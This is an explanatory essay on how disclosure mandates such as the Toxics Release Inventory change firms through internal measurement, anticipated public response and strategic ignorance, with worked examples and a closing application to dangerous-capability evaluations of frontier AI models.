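# How disclosure mandates change firms through internal measurement, and whether this would work on AI developers

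## Disclosure mandates and the ways they can change a firm

A disclosure mandate is a law that requires a firm to report facts about a hazard but does not limit the hazard. A factory under such a law may release as much of a chemical as its permits allow, so long as it reports the amount. Governments have written such mandates for pollution, mortgage lending, food ingredients and company accounts, usually hoping that readers of the reports will put pressure on the firms.

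Much of the research on pollution disclosure concerns one American programme, the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), under which plants report their yearly releases of listed chemicals and the government publishes them. Reported releases fell by nearly half in the programme's early years, although the law did not require any cuts. One explanation is that people who read the reports pressed the plants to reduce their releases. Another is that managers learned something about their plants by calculating the releases and acted on it, whether or not outsiders paid attention. The two explanations have different implications for hazards that outsiders cannot easily see or judge, which may include the dangerous abilities of AI models.

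### From Bhopal to the Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 a cloud of methyl isocyanate, an extremely toxic gas, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people in a night. The following year a similar plant in West Virginia had a serious release of its own. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, and section 313 of that act created the TRI. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal pollution regulator, runs the inventory and tells its history this way in EPA's *What is the Toxics Release Inventory?*

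The TRI is less closely connected to Bhopal than that history suggests. It deals mainly with routine releases, most of them intentional and lawful. *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) describes it as a last-minute addition to an accident-planning bill, which few people noticed. Three senators negotiated most of the provision, and two researchers working with INFORM, a New York environmental research group, explained to congressional staff why the public needed the data. Neither the EPA nor most environmental groups took much interest. Disclosure seemed weak compared with pollution limits backed by penalties, and it meant more paperwork for the EPA, which already had too much.

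Under the U.S. Code's *Toxic chemical release forms* (42 U.S.C. 11023), an individual plant must report if it has ten or more full-time employees, belongs to a covered industry, and in the past year either used more than 10,000 pounds of a listed chemical or manufactured or processed more than 25,000 pounds of it. The 25,000-pound threshold started at 75,000 pounds and fell over the first three rounds of reports. Congress started with manufacturing, and the EPA added seven more sectors in 1997 and natural gas processing in 2021. The EPA's list now has 799 individual chemicals and 33 categories. Some substances have far lower thresholds. Water Online (2026) reports a threshold of 100 pounds for a newly listed PFAS, one of a group of very persistent industrial chemicals. For 2023, the EPA counted 19,147 reporting manufacturers, 88% of all the plants that reported, which implies a total of about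 21,800.

The plant fills in a form for each chemical, reporting how much entered each part of the environment over the year, the largest amount on site at any time (as a range), how the plant treats its waste, and how well the treatment works. A senior official responsible for the people who prepared the report must sign a statement that it is accurate and complete. This requirement may help measurement change the firm, because the figures reach at least one person with the authority to act on them.

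The plant sends the form to the EPA and to its state, and the EPA publishes the data. According to EPA's *Basics of TRI Reporting*, forms are now due on 1 July, preliminary figures for each plant go online in mid-July, the full dataset follows in October and an official analysis comes out in January. Publication was much slower in the first round. According to the timeline in EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Program*, plants had to report their 1987 releases by 1 July 1988, and the first national report came out in June 1989.

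### A duty to produce a figure, which need not be a measurement

The 1986 law did not make plants install monitors. Subsection (g)(2) lets a plant use data it already collects under other laws and, where such data are not readily available, "reasonable estimates of the amounts involved". The same subsection states that nothing in the section requires monitoring or measurement beyond what other laws demand. When Congress later extended the reports to cover waste before recycling and treatment, it kept this allowance. The provision, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, calls for estimates from "best engineering judgment" where measurements are not readily available.

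So the TRI requires measurement only in a weak sense. A plant has to produce a number and someone has to sign for it, but how much anyone learns depends on how the plant produces the number. Suppose an engineer adds up the solvent that the plant bought, subtracts what left in the product and what went to the recycler, and finds a gap of forty tons. The plant now knows that it lost forty tons of solvent it had paid for. Another engineer might instead multiply the year's output by a standard emission factor from a handbook. That number would satisfy the form just as well, but the plant would learn nothing new, because the number is only its output in different units.

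Congress knew about the first method, which the statute calls "mass balance." It ordered the National Academy of Sciences to study whether mass balance could help assess the accuracy of release figures, but did not require plants to use it. Fung and O'Rourke report in *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up* that the EPA inspected only about 3% of firms in a given year, so a plant that guessed carelessly ran little risk. Anything managers learned from the TRI therefore came from a fairly undemanding exercise. A stricter duty might teach them more, or most of the benefit might come from having to write down any number at all.

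The drafters do not seem to have considered this. The statute lists the forms' purposes as informing the public and governments, helping researchers, guiding new regulations and "other similar purposes", with no mention of the plant's own managers.

### The standard theory: readers act first

Most scholars explain how disclosure mandates work by what readers do with the information. In *Targeted Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) define "targeted transparency" as policies in which government compels firms or agencies to disclose information in a standard format to reduce a specific risk or improve a service. *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) gives the most developed account of when such policies work. It examines eight American mandates and argues that a mandate works only when its information becomes "embedded" in the everyday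 decisions of both the people who use it and the firms that disclose it.

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004), which the same four authors wrote two years earlier, sets out the steps in an "action cycle." A mandate produces new information, users take it in and change what they do, and the firm notices and responds. Any of these steps can fail. Users will ignore information that does not help them with something they already want, that reaches them at the wrong time or place, or that they cannot understand. A firm will respond only if it can distinguish the users' reaction from everything else that affects its sales, and cares about that reaction.

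Restaurant grades in Los Angeles County show the cycle working. From 1997, restaurants had to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window, where customers could see it when choosing where to eat. Restaurants with high grades gained revenue and those with a C lost it. Hygiene improved, and hospital admissions for food-related illness dropped. As the theory requires, customers responded to the grades first and restaurants then responded to the customers.

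The TRI fits much less well. Fung and colleagues rated it "moderately effective", and found that most home buyers, job seekers, consumers and investors did not habitually consider toxic releases in their choices. Yet reported releases fell substantially. Another of their cases, the rule that employers must tell workers about hazardous chemicals, is similar. Workers made little use of the safety sheets, many of which were hard to follow, but in one survey 30% of employers had switched to safer chemicals. Fear of lawsuits may explain some of that switching. But employers also received the information, from the manufacturers who sold them the chemicals, and some may not have known before what they were buying.

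Lee objects in *Information Disclosure and Environmental Regulation* that the theory assumes users act first, but firms may have reasons to change that do not depend on users acting at all.

### Three ways to change without a push from readers

The first is the measurement effect, the change in a firm's conduct caused by its own knowledge of the hazard, before anyone outside sees the figure. The forty tons of lost solvent are a simple example. Lee calls this "internal learning" and reports finding it in interviews with managers at eighteen firms in an Indonesian pollution-rating programme. Fung and O'Rourke discuss a similar view of the TRI. They accept that the reports revealed some ways to cut both pollution and costs, but doubt that the effect goes very far. Once the savings run out, further cuts cost money, and they think it too charitable to expect costly voluntary cuts from an industry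 whose trade association sued to stop the EPA from lengthening the chemical list.

In anticipated response, the firm changes because it expects that outsiders might react, whether or not they ever do. For example, a company may cut its releases to stay off a newspaper's list of worst polluters, even though no reporter may ever open the data. Weil and colleagues noted in 2013 that some chemical companies took steps to cut pollution before the public and press had responded. The 2004 paper presents anticipated response as a variation within the action cycle. But the distinction makes a large practical difference, because a mandate that works through anticipation needs readers who could plausibly make trouble for the firm, while one that works through measurement doesn't need readers at all.

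In peer comparison, a firm uses other firms' published figures to judge and improve its own performance. For example, a plant manager who sees that a rival makes the same product with a third of the waste learns that such a low level is possible. This is also a kind of learning inside the firm, and writers often group it with the measurement effect, but it requires other firms' figures to be published.

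The measurement effect and anticipated response are hard to tell apart from the outside. Fung and colleagues report that manufacturers promised drastic reductions nearly a year before the public first saw data on their releases. Going by the EPA's dates, they made these promises around the time the first forms were due, in the summer of 1988. Managers had probably just seen their own totals for the first time, and they knew everyone else would soon see them too. The promises are evidence against a theory in which readers must act first, but they fit the measurement effect and anticipated response equally well.

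### Four steps from ignorance to outside pressure

Comparing firms under different duties would tell these effects apart. A law can impose a duty to measure (produce the figure), a duty to report (give it to a regulator) and a duty to publish (make it public), and it can impose each without the next. No law controls what readers then do. The sequence below has a starting point and four steps, which are the three duties and the readers' response. The tonnages are invented, for a single plant.

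| Situation of the firm | Releases (tons) | Effect of the step | What the step can include |
|---|---|---|---|
| No figure exists | 100 | | |
| The firm measures and keeps the figure private | 92 | M = 8 | The measurement effect |
| It also reports to a regulator | 90 | R = 2 | Fear of the regulator, and whatever the regulator does |
| The figure is public, but no reader has acted | 78 | P = 12 | Anticipated response to the public; peer comparison |
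| Readers act on it | 70 | U = 8 | User response: customers, investors, neighbours, campaigners |

The total change is the sum of what each step adds:

Total = M + R + P + U = 8 + 2 + 12 + 8 = 30 tons.

The terms always add up to the total because each is the difference between one row and the next. But they are not fixed quantities that carry over from one law to another, because the steps can interact. Managers may discover a cheap repair when they first measure, but not make it until publication is near. The cut then counts under P, although nobody would have known what to repair without the measurement. Conversely, a firm that made all its easy cuts after measuring has fewer left to make when the figure becomes public, so P looks small. A low M therefore shows only that knowledge alone did not move the firm, and the knowledge may still have been useful.

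The rows also describe the rules a firm expects to face, not moments in time. A plant that measures in June, knowing that the EPA will publish the figure in July, is already in the fourth row. Observing M by itself requires firms that measure and expect the figure to stay private.

A study isolates a channel only if it compares two adjacent rows. A study of the same plants before and after the TRI compares the first row with the last, so it finds the total of 30 tons but cannot divide it among the channels. Showing that customers and investors ignored the data removes U but leaves M + R + P. That remainder is larger than the measurement effect, since more than half of it in the invented plant comes from publication. Comparing firms that report privately with firms that report publicly gives P + U, or P alone if one can show that no reader acted. The TRI itself is little help in separating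 the channels, because it introduced all the duties together and only about two weeks now separate the reporting deadline from the first publication.

### The same question for AI developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could seriously help someone carry out acts such as building a biological weapon or launching a major cyberattack, or could carry them out itself. For instance, testers might have the model attack a simulated company network and record how far it gets. The result is the counterpart of the release figure. It describes a hazard but does not by itself oblige the developer to reduce that hazard.

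Legislators have begun to write disclosure duties for these companies, and the question is whether a duty to run such evaluations would change how developers build, protect and release their models, and if so, at which of the four steps. The TRI accepts reasonable estimates, which a plant can work out from its purchase records and permits. A developer that has not tested a model may have very little to base an estimate on, so a law that copied this provision could end up collecting opinions.

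The split between M and P matters even more for the design of such a law. Developers and governments have good reason to keep some results confidential, because a detailed account of how a model can help build a weapon may help someone who wants to build one. A law could require the tests and keep the results private with little loss of effect if most of the change comes from M, but it would lose most of its effect if the change comes from P.

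## How measuring a hazard can change a firm from the inside

For an internal figure to change a firm, someone at the plant first has to produce it, and managers have to learn something new from it. The figure must then reach a person who can spend money or change a process. That person has to turn it into a target and make somebody responsible for meeting it, and engineers have to find reductions that the firm is willing to pay for. A disclosure mandate compels only the first of these steps, so the size of the measurement effect depends on how often the others follow.

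### Producing a figure and learning from it

Many plants never produced a figure for their releases. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that at least 36% of the plants that should have reported their 1988 releases had not done so, because they did not know about the requirement or ignored it (Peach, 1991, *EPA's Toxic Release Inventory Program*). Some plants that did report missed chemicals because suppliers sold them under trade names, which could lead a plant to conclude wrongly that it used nothing on the list.

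The figures that plants did produce could be badly wrong. In June 1988 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, warned reporters that a release estimate might be off by up to a factor of ten. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's newsletter *Communicating Title III* (1988) enclosed the warning for members. It also pointed out that the form recorded only the main method of estimation, so a plant that monitored 60% of its sources and guessed the rest would put down "monitoring". The GAO found that the EPA's regional offices had checked data quality at only 27 of more than 19,000 plants, so the agency was unlikely to notice errors.

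Even so, the first disclosures reportedly shocked both regulators and corporate officers, Karkkainen writes in *Framing Rules*, which restates an argument from a 2001 article. Many said they had not known how much toxic pollution was going into the environment, because nobody had ever asked.

A profit-seeking firm has a reason to track how much of its chemicals it wastes, because chemicals cost money, but it may still not do so unless a law requires it. *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) offers a possible explanation. In its model, people cannot attend to everything that affects their output, so they choose what to watch, and they can work for years without learning from data they already have. The researchers tested the model with seaweed farmers in Indonesia, who paid no attention to the size of the pods they planted, although size affected the harvest.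 Trials on the farmers' own plots gave them access to the relevant data, but they changed what they did only after the researchers gave them summaries that pointed out the relationship.

A plant's purchase records and waste bills are rather like the raw results of those trials. To fill in the TRI form, somebody has to add them up into one number for each chemical, which may be enough for a manager to notice a loss. But the number is a yearly total for the whole plant, so it doesn't show which tank or valve is responsible. Fung and O'Rourke report that some plants went further than the law required and installed systems to monitor and account for their emissions, and that managers found these more valuable than they had expected. Other firms had a legal reason not to look at all, because knowing about a release could expose them to liability.

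### What a corrected figure is worth

Suppose a plant believes that it loses 20 tonnes of solvent a year, for which it pays $1,500 a tonne. A recovery unit would cost $60,000 a year and capture 80% of whatever the plant loses. The yearly saving would be:

20 tonnes × 0.8 × $1,500 = $24,000

This is $36,000 less than the unit costs, so the plant does not buy it. A new law then requires the plant to estimate its releases, and the estimate comes to 100 tonnes. The sum is now:

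100 tonnes × 0.8 × $1,500 = $120,000

The plant buys the unit, and its releases fall from 100 tonnes to 20. No outsider has seen the figure, so the whole 80-tonne cut is a measurement effect.

| Loss the plant believes in (tonnes) | Value of the solvent per tonne | Yearly saving | Yearly cost of the unit | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1,500 | $24,000 | $60,000 | No |
| 100 | $1,500 | $120,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
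| 20 | $0 | $0 | $60,000 | No |
| 100 | $0 | $0 | $60,000 | No |

Each tonne of losses is worth $1,200 in recovered solvent, so the unit pays for itself once losses pass 50 tonnes. A new estimate changes what the managers do only if it moves their belief from one side of 50 tonnes to the other. If the estimate had been 45 tonnes, they would have learned that the plant was losing more than twice what they thought, and would still have done nothing. A new estimate can also increase releases. Managers at another plant might already run the unit because they believe the plant loses 100 tonnes. If they find that it loses only 20, they can save money by switching the unit off, and releases rise from 4 tonnes to 20.

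The last two rows of the table set the solvent's value to zero. The managers still learn that the hazard is five times as large as they thought, but the unit still costs $60,000 and now saves nothing at any tonnage, so knowledge alone gives them no financial reason to act. They may still act out of concern for their workers and neighbours, which would also be a measurement effect. Or they may act because they expect a newspaper story or a stricter law, which is anticipated response.

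The example also assumes that a firm takes up every project that pays for itself, but real firms turn some of them down. EHS Today's *GAO*, a trade magazine's summary of a later GAO report, notes that firms may reject ways of preventing pollution as not "sufficiently profitable" even when the benefits exceed the costs. A project that saves a little money has to compete with more profitable ones for capital and engineers' time. In that report, GAO found that about a quarter to a third of reporting firms took at least one measure to prevent pollution in each year from 1991 to 1998. Most of the industry participants, regulators and analysts it contacted thought that further cost-effective opportunities existed. By then firms had been producing TRI figures for up to eleven years, so ignorance of the totals is unlikely to explain all the savings they had passed up.

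### Reaching someone who can act

At the solvent plant, somebody has to approve the $60,000, and the engineer who fills in the form probably can't. The senior official who signs the form may have the authority, but can sign without thinking about the figures, particularly if there is nothing to compare them with.

Karkkainen argues that the standard form lets head office compare one plant with another, or this year with last, because every plant reports in the same units and under the same definitions. Head office can then judge a plant manager on pollution much as it judges the same manager on costs. The firm can make these comparisons without publishing anything, because it already has all the figures. However, the figures are in pounds, and a pound of one listed chemical can be a thousand times as toxic as a pound of another. A manager whose bonus depends on the total therefore has a reason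 to cut the heaviest releases, even if others are more toxic.

Shroff argues in *Corporate Investment and Changes in GAAP* (2017) that changes to GAAP, the American accounting standards, can inform a company's own managers as well as its shareholders and lenders. If a new rule makes a company gather information it didn't have before, its managers may invest differently, and Shroff finds changes in investment that fit this. This suggests that measuring pollution could also change managers' decisions, but the evidence is not conclusive, because shareholders and lenders see the new accounts too and may have influenced the investment changes.

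Kraft, Abel and Stephan offer a different account, based on emotion and attention, in a workshop paper in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), which draws partly on a 2002 article by Stephan. New figures may surprise or shock people, embarrass the company and move pollution up its leaders' agenda. A manager can be shocked by figures no one else has seen, but embarrassment usually requires someone else to know, though it may be enough that the manager's superiors do.

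Doshi, Dowell and Toffel hypothesise that plants improve more after a disclosure mandate when they face greater pressure, from inside or outside, and have better access to the capabilities they need. Union Carbide had plenty of both after Bhopal. Its senior management set new waste-reduction goals in late 1988, a few months after the first TRI forms were due. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Union Carbide Details Antipollution Program*, the company also added waste-reduction measures to more than 45% of the projects it had under review. Such changes are probably cheapest at that stage, since the engineers are still drawing the plans. A small firm with no new projects and no spare engineer might learn as much from its own form but be unable to act on it.

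### Monsanto turns a figure into a target

Monsanto, then one of the five largest American chemical producers, left an unusually full record of what it did with its first figures. *Your Right To Know What You Breathe And Drink* (Russell, 1988) reported that the company estimated it had released about 20 million pounds of chemicals into the air in 1987 and another 217 million pounds into underground wells. Monsanto spent more than a year preparing to explain these numbers, and tested its materials on focus groups. In late June 1988, just before the reporting deadline, it briefed employees, neighbours and the press, and promised to cut its air emissions by 90%. Russell gives the target date as the end of 1991, while the company's own later papers give the end of 1992.

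Monsanto's *Environmental Annual Review Questions and Answers* (1994) reports that the company met its goal worldwide but fell short in the United States, where it cut toxic air emissions by 81%. Monsanto wrote the document to help its staff answer awkward questions, so it is hardly neutral, but some of the answers are quite frank. Capital spending rose in 1992 as the company "raced to install equipment" before the deadline, which suggests that the deadline mattered as well as the size of the target. In the Los Angeles Times' *Environmentalists List Top Polluters*, the campaign group Citizen Action names Monsanto among the companies that had taken "real actions" by changing processes or installing equipment.

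Monsanto's pledge seems to have been driven more by public and regulatory pressure than by savings, although writers often cite it as proof that measuring pollution makes firms reduce it. The programme cost about $130 million, and Monsanto describes the return from saved materials and lower disposal costs as small. Its position was closer to that of the plant with worthless solvent than to that of the plant that bought the recovery unit. Fung and O'Rourke quote its vice chairman as saying of the original figures, "we knew the public wasn't going to like it." When asked why it was really making reductions, the company said that it wanted none of its plants on the government's lists of top polluters, that the public expected it, and that it preferred to cut waste in its own way before regulators told it how. It also hoped for an advantage over competitors who would have to start later.

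So Monsanto is mostly an example of anticipated response. The company needed the figure to see the problem and set a target, but it probably would not have spent $130 million if it had expected to keep the figure private.

The public reacted mildly. Few people asked questions at the briefings, and a Monsanto manager told Russell that the response was "kind of underwhelming". The Chemical Manufacturers Association wrote that its member companies had "heaved a collective sigh of relief", but advised them to prepare for a backlash because campaigners had not yet had time to study the data. Monsanto kept spending for four more years. Expecting trouble can evidently keep a firm spending for years even if little trouble comes, perhaps because new figures come out every year.

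The pledge also influenced at least one other company's thinking. An internal planning document at Vista, another chemical firm, lists the published goals of Monsanto and Union Carbide, including the 90% cut. This is close to peer comparison, although Vista listed its competitors' promises rather than their chemical releases, and could do so only because they had announced them.

### When the target replaces the hazard

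A firm that manages by a number will try to improve that number. Monsanto promised to stop nearly all injection of hazardous chemicals into deep wells by the end of 1999. It said it made the promise "not because of a hazard" but because the quantities were large and the public expected cuts, and that it would measure its success by its place on the list of top polluters. If deep injection was as safe as the company believed, the effort might have done more good elsewhere.

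Some reported reductions came from changes in who reported the waste. Monsanto ran several units that belonged to other companies, and planned to have the owners report the waste from them, which would lower Monsanto's total without changing the amount released. Monsanto attributed 26 million pounds of a 28-million-pound fall in its worldwide air emissions between 1992 and 1993 to the closure of one unit in Wales. The closure did cut emissions, but a company can close a unit for many reasons. GAO found in 1994 that the EPA could not determine whether reported reductions in waste reflected better performance or changes in production and estimation methods.

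Monsanto's papers also show that the last step, finding affordable reductions, was much harder for some chemicals than for others. A plant in Illinois recovered and sold more of its hydrogen chloride, and sent 9 million pounds less to the public sewage works in a year, as in the solvent example but on a larger scale. The company had also developed a cleaner process for making one of its rubber chemicals, which used less material and avoided paying for chlorine that ended up as waste. But the process needed a new plant, and Monsanto would have had to write off the old one, so it was still "studying its options". Monsanto had no good remedy for the ammonium sulfate that made up most of its well waste, and more measurement would not have produced one. It had tried for years to recover the ammonia, and eventually offered a million-dollar prize to anyone who could work out how.

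### The smelter that closed

The best example of learning through measurement is a wire manufacturer in Georgia. It had run a copper smelter for decades without wondering whether it emitted dioxins, a family of very toxic compounds that can form during smelting. When the EPA added dioxins to the TRI list, the company worked out its emissions and discovered that its smelter was the largest source of dioxins among the reporting plants in the state, and one of the largest in the country. The emissions were legal, but the company priced several ways to reduce them and soon decided to close the smelter.

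A risk-communication consultant tells this story to show that the TRI creates a corporate obligation to know alongside the community's right to know. It is convincing on that point because dioxins have no value to a wire maker and do not show up in its purchasing records, so nothing in the normal course of business would have led anyone to look for them. A company might eventually notice a solvent loss in its accounts, but someone had to ask specifically about the dioxins.

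The story is weaker evidence about why the company acted. The same consultant gives five reasons why firms cut their releases. Four involve outsiders or a concern about them: pressure from people who read the figures, head office's fear of that pressure, rivalry over positions on the list, and lawsuits. The fifth, recovering wasted chemicals, does not apply here, because a company would not close a smelter to recover lost dioxin. The company knew that the EPA would publish its figure, and it may also have had commercial doubts about an old smelter. A single anonymous case cannot show what the company would have done if the figure had stayed private.

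### What managers say about their motives

In the GAO review that Peach presented, over 80% of surveyed plants described public demand for their data as "mild to weak", so most of them were probably not responding to widespread anger from neighbours. But requests for data are a poor measure of public pressure, because one call from a reporter may worry a plant manager more than fifty requests from students, and a manager who has had no calls may still fear getting one. Peach also told the subcommittee that public access to the data had prompted some major companies to set reduction goals.

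Kraft, Abel and Stephan cite a survey in which more than half of the corporate leaders acknowledged that pressure from community activists had affected their companies' behaviour, and that this had sometimes reduced pollution. This is compatible with the GAO's result, though the two seem to conflict, because the surveys asked different questions. The GAO asked plants how many people wanted the figures, while the other survey asked company leaders whether activists had ever made a difference. Both results could be true of a large company with thirty plants that attract little local interest and one in a bitter local dispute.

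Neither result isolates the effect of knowledge, and surveys of this kind probably cannot. Managers have reasons to slant their answers. Saying they spotted an inefficiency is more flattering than saying they gave in to a campaign, and a company facing lawsuits will be careful about what it admits it knew, and when. Environmental managers may credit the TRI because it made their department more important. People who approved a project for several reasons also tend to remember only one of them once it has succeeded.

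Even an honest manager would struggle to answer, because the question is about something that never happened. Fung and O'Rourke quote an environmental manager at Dow Chemical who thought that "mandatory disclosure" had done more to make companies cut emissions voluntarily than all other legislation put together. But the TRI had introduced measuring and publishing together, so he could not know which had made the difference. It would be more useful to ask when the firm approved a particular project, who had seen the figure by then, and what return the firm expected. Monsanto's statement about its small return is better evidence than most survey answers because it concerns a sum of money and does not especially flatter the company.

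A better test compares firms that measure in private with firms that also publish the results. Tomar (2023) studied greenhouse-gas reporting by American industrial plants and concluded that measurement without disclosure does not seem to reduce emissions.

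## Why firms avoid measuring, and what a duty to measure changes

Some firms had no figure for their releases because nobody had thought to ask for one. Others chose not to measure them because knowing about a hazard would bring liability or a duty to disclose it. This choice, called strategic ignorance, prevents the measurement effect because a firm cannot act on a figure it doesn't have.

The consultant who told the story of the Georgia smelter thinks strategic ignorance was common before the TRI. Plant managers often knew little about their emissions because their lawyers had advised them not to find out. A company that measured voluntarily might then have to tell its neighbours, which invited lawsuits, or keep quiet and risk a worse scandal if the figure leaked. In court, "we had no idea" was a better defence than admitting that the company knew and did nothing. In medical malpractice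 law, by contrast, a doctor who considered a diagnosis and wrongly ruled it out is in a stronger position than one who never thought of it. So the advantage of ignorance must come from something particular to toxic injuries.

### How toxic-injury law rewards not looking

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, traces the advantage of not testing to the rules of proof. Suppose a worker develops cancer twenty years after handling a solvent. To win damages, the worker must show that the solvent more likely than not caused the cancer, and American courts expect scientific research showing that it can cause such an illness. The manufacturer is usually best placed to do this research, because it knows what the product contains and can often keep the recipe secret. If no one has done the research, the case will generally fail, which Wagner calls "immunity for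 ignorance".

The other half of the argument is that firms face a "penalty for knowledge". A manufacturer that tests its solvent and finds a risk may give the worker the evidence that was missing. Some courts excuse firms whose research was "state of the art" from liability for hazards that only later science revealed. But not every state accepts this defence, plaintiffs typically choose where to sue, and a jury may decide that a good testing programme fell slightly short. A firm that pays for careful research can therefore end up more exposed to liability than a competitor that did none.

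Wagner reports that more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research. Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) found that the simplest safety facts were missing for most of the important chemicals sold in the United States. Government laboratories were not making up for the missing research. By 1987 they had run animal cancer tests on only 308 of the 594 substances that agencies had nominated, and each study took roughly six to eight years.

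These figures are consistent with strategic ignorance but don't establish it. Toxicity tests are expensive, and other firms selling the same chemical benefit from them for free, so a manufacturer might skip them even if it didn't fear lawsuits. Wagner infers the motive from the incentives and the shortage of tests, and notes that apparently nobody had studied how liability rules affect testing for this kind of harm.

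The argument also applies to fewer cases than the lawyers' advice suggests. It concerns latent harms, which appear years after exposure and could have many causes. If a gas cloud kills people overnight, as at Bhopal, the victims' families do not need the company's research to show what happened. Nor do victims need it when doctors can trace a very rare disease to one substance. Courts can also hold a manufacturer responsible for dangers it should have known about, in which case failing to investigate is itself a fault.

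Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, was more hopeful about strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Such a firm has good reason to find out about its risks, since it will pay for the harm whether or not it knew of them, and knowing might help it prevent some. Wagner objects that this assumes victims can prove their case without the firm's help. Which argument holds depends on whether anyone else can produce the proof. If independent scientists have already shown that a chemical is dangerous, a firm gains little by not studying it, and Shavell's reasoning looks sound. Wagner's objection looks stronger when only the manufacturer is likely to study the chemical.

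Plants that report to the TRI are probably closer to Shavell's case. Most of the listed chemicals are there because regulators already regard them as toxic, but a plant could still avoid knowing how much it released. That figure would help a plaintiff too, though neighbours can sometimes sample the air or water themselves.

### How a duty to tell can discourage testing

Liability is one reason firms avoid measuring. A disclosure mandate can give them another if it requires them to report what they know but does not require them to measure.

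Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or hazardous. Buyers will pay 100 if they know it is safe, 40 if they know it is hazardous, and 70 if nobody knows. A test costs 5 and always gives the right answer. If the law makes the firm disclose the result, a firm that tests can expect:

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 − 5 = 65

A firm that does not test gets a price of 70. Good news from a test would raise that price by 30 and bad news would lower it by 30. On average the test would leave the price unchanged and the firm would have to pay the fee, so it does not test.

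Now let the firm keep quiet about a bad result, and suppose that a silent firm can still sell for 70:

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 70 − 5 = 80

The firm tests, because good news still brings in an extra 30 and bad news costs it nothing.

Buyers may not go on paying 70 for long, however. Once they realise that firms test and hide the bad results, they will treat silence as a warning. How far the price falls depends on how many firms have an innocent reason for being silent. Imagine 100 firms, of which 50 can test for 5 and 50 find testing far too expensive. Of the 50 that test, 25 announce that their product is safe and 25 say nothing. That leaves 75 silent firms, of which 25 have safe products without knowing it and 50 have hazardous ones. The price of a silent firm's product is then:

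(25 × 100 + 50 × 40) ÷ 75 = 60

If all 100 firms could test cheaply, buyers would conclude that every silent firm had something to hide, and would pay only 40.

| Rule | What buyers pay a silent firm | Expected return if the firm tests | Return if it does not | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms must disclose results | 70 | 65 | 70 | No |
| Firms may stay silent, and buyers read nothing into it | 70 | 80 | 70 | Yes |
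| Firms may stay silent, and half of them cannot afford to test | 60 | 75 | 60 | Yes |
| Firms may stay silent, and all of them can afford to test | 40 | 65 | 40 | Yes |

Firms gain more from testing when buyers suspect that silent firms are hiding bad results. A firm that has not tested cannot show that it isn't hiding something, so suspicion lowers the price it gets too. The gain from testing is 10 when a silent firm's product sells for 70, 15 when it sells for 60 and 25 when it sells for 40. A duty to disclose removes this pressure to test. Buyers who trust the law to make firms reveal bad results can take silence to mean that the firm has not tested, and they keep paying it 70.

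Economists call the last row of the table "unravelling". The firm with the best product reveals its quality to stand out, then the next best does the same, and so on until only the worst are silent. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of this research, lists the conditions that unravelling needs, including that sellers know their own quality, that disclosure costs nothing, and that buyers draw sensible conclusions from silence. Buyers often fail to draw those conclusions. For example, restaurants did not usually show customers their hygiene reports until regulations required it, and few customers seem to have assumed the worst.

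Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, were among the first to treat testing and disclosure as a single problem. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, built a fuller model in which testing costs some firms more than others. They proved that information about a product's risk is worth less to a firm under mandatory disclosure than under voluntary disclosure, so fewer firms acquire it. Unlike in the example, some firms still test under a mandate, because knowing the risk helps them set a better price even if they have to publish the result. Under voluntary disclosure, unravelling is only partial, as in the third row, because firms with bad news can hide among those that never tested.

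They also showed that either rule can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers whatever firms know, while voluntary disclosure leads more firms to investigate risks and brings more good news to buyers. The difference disappears under strict liability, because buyers who are sure of compensation don't care about the risk. Wagner's objection applies here too, since a buyer who could never prove what caused an illness can't be sure of compensation.

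All this depends on buyers paying extra for a safe product. The people at risk from a factory's emissions are mostly its neighbours, who may not buy anything from it. A plant therefore gains little by announcing that its releases are low, and may face a lawsuit or a campaign against it if it finds they are high. It has little reason to measure even if it may keep the result private, so relaxing a duty to disclose would probably not produce many new measurements of pollution.

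### When the firm can fix the problem

Polinsky and Shavell's firms cannot repair a hazard after finding it, but real firms sometimes can, and this changes the answer. Suppose the firm in the example can make a hazardous product safe for 20 and then sell it for 100. Even if it must disclose the result, testing now brings:

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (100 − 20) − 5 = 85

This is more than the 70 the firm would get without testing. The firm gains from testing whenever the repair costs less than 50. A duty to disclose therefore discourages testing mainly when a firm fears finding a problem it can't afford to fix.

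The firm tests more readily but repairs less if it may stay silent about the results. If the product sells for 70 when the firm says nothing, a repair raises the price by only 30, so the firm won't make one that costs 40. Under a duty to disclose, it would both run the test and make the repair. More testing therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the hazard, and a law that allowed secrecy to encourage testing could leave more hazardous products on the market.

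A firm that knows about the hazard and has to tell buyers will pay up to 60 for a repair, because the repair raises the price from 40 to 100. A firm that can choose not to know will not test if the repair would cost more than 50. Adding a duty to measure would bring about the repairs that cost between 50 and 60, and would warn buyers about hazards that cost too much to repair.

### Enforcing disclosure does not solve the problem

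Drug companies have been caught hiding bad results. Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx in 2004 after a trial linked long use to heart attacks and strokes, and it later emerged that the company had failed to warn of the dangers earlier. After several such scandals, Congress passed a law in 2007 requiring companies to post trial results within a year. Campaigners have since called for stricter enforcement.

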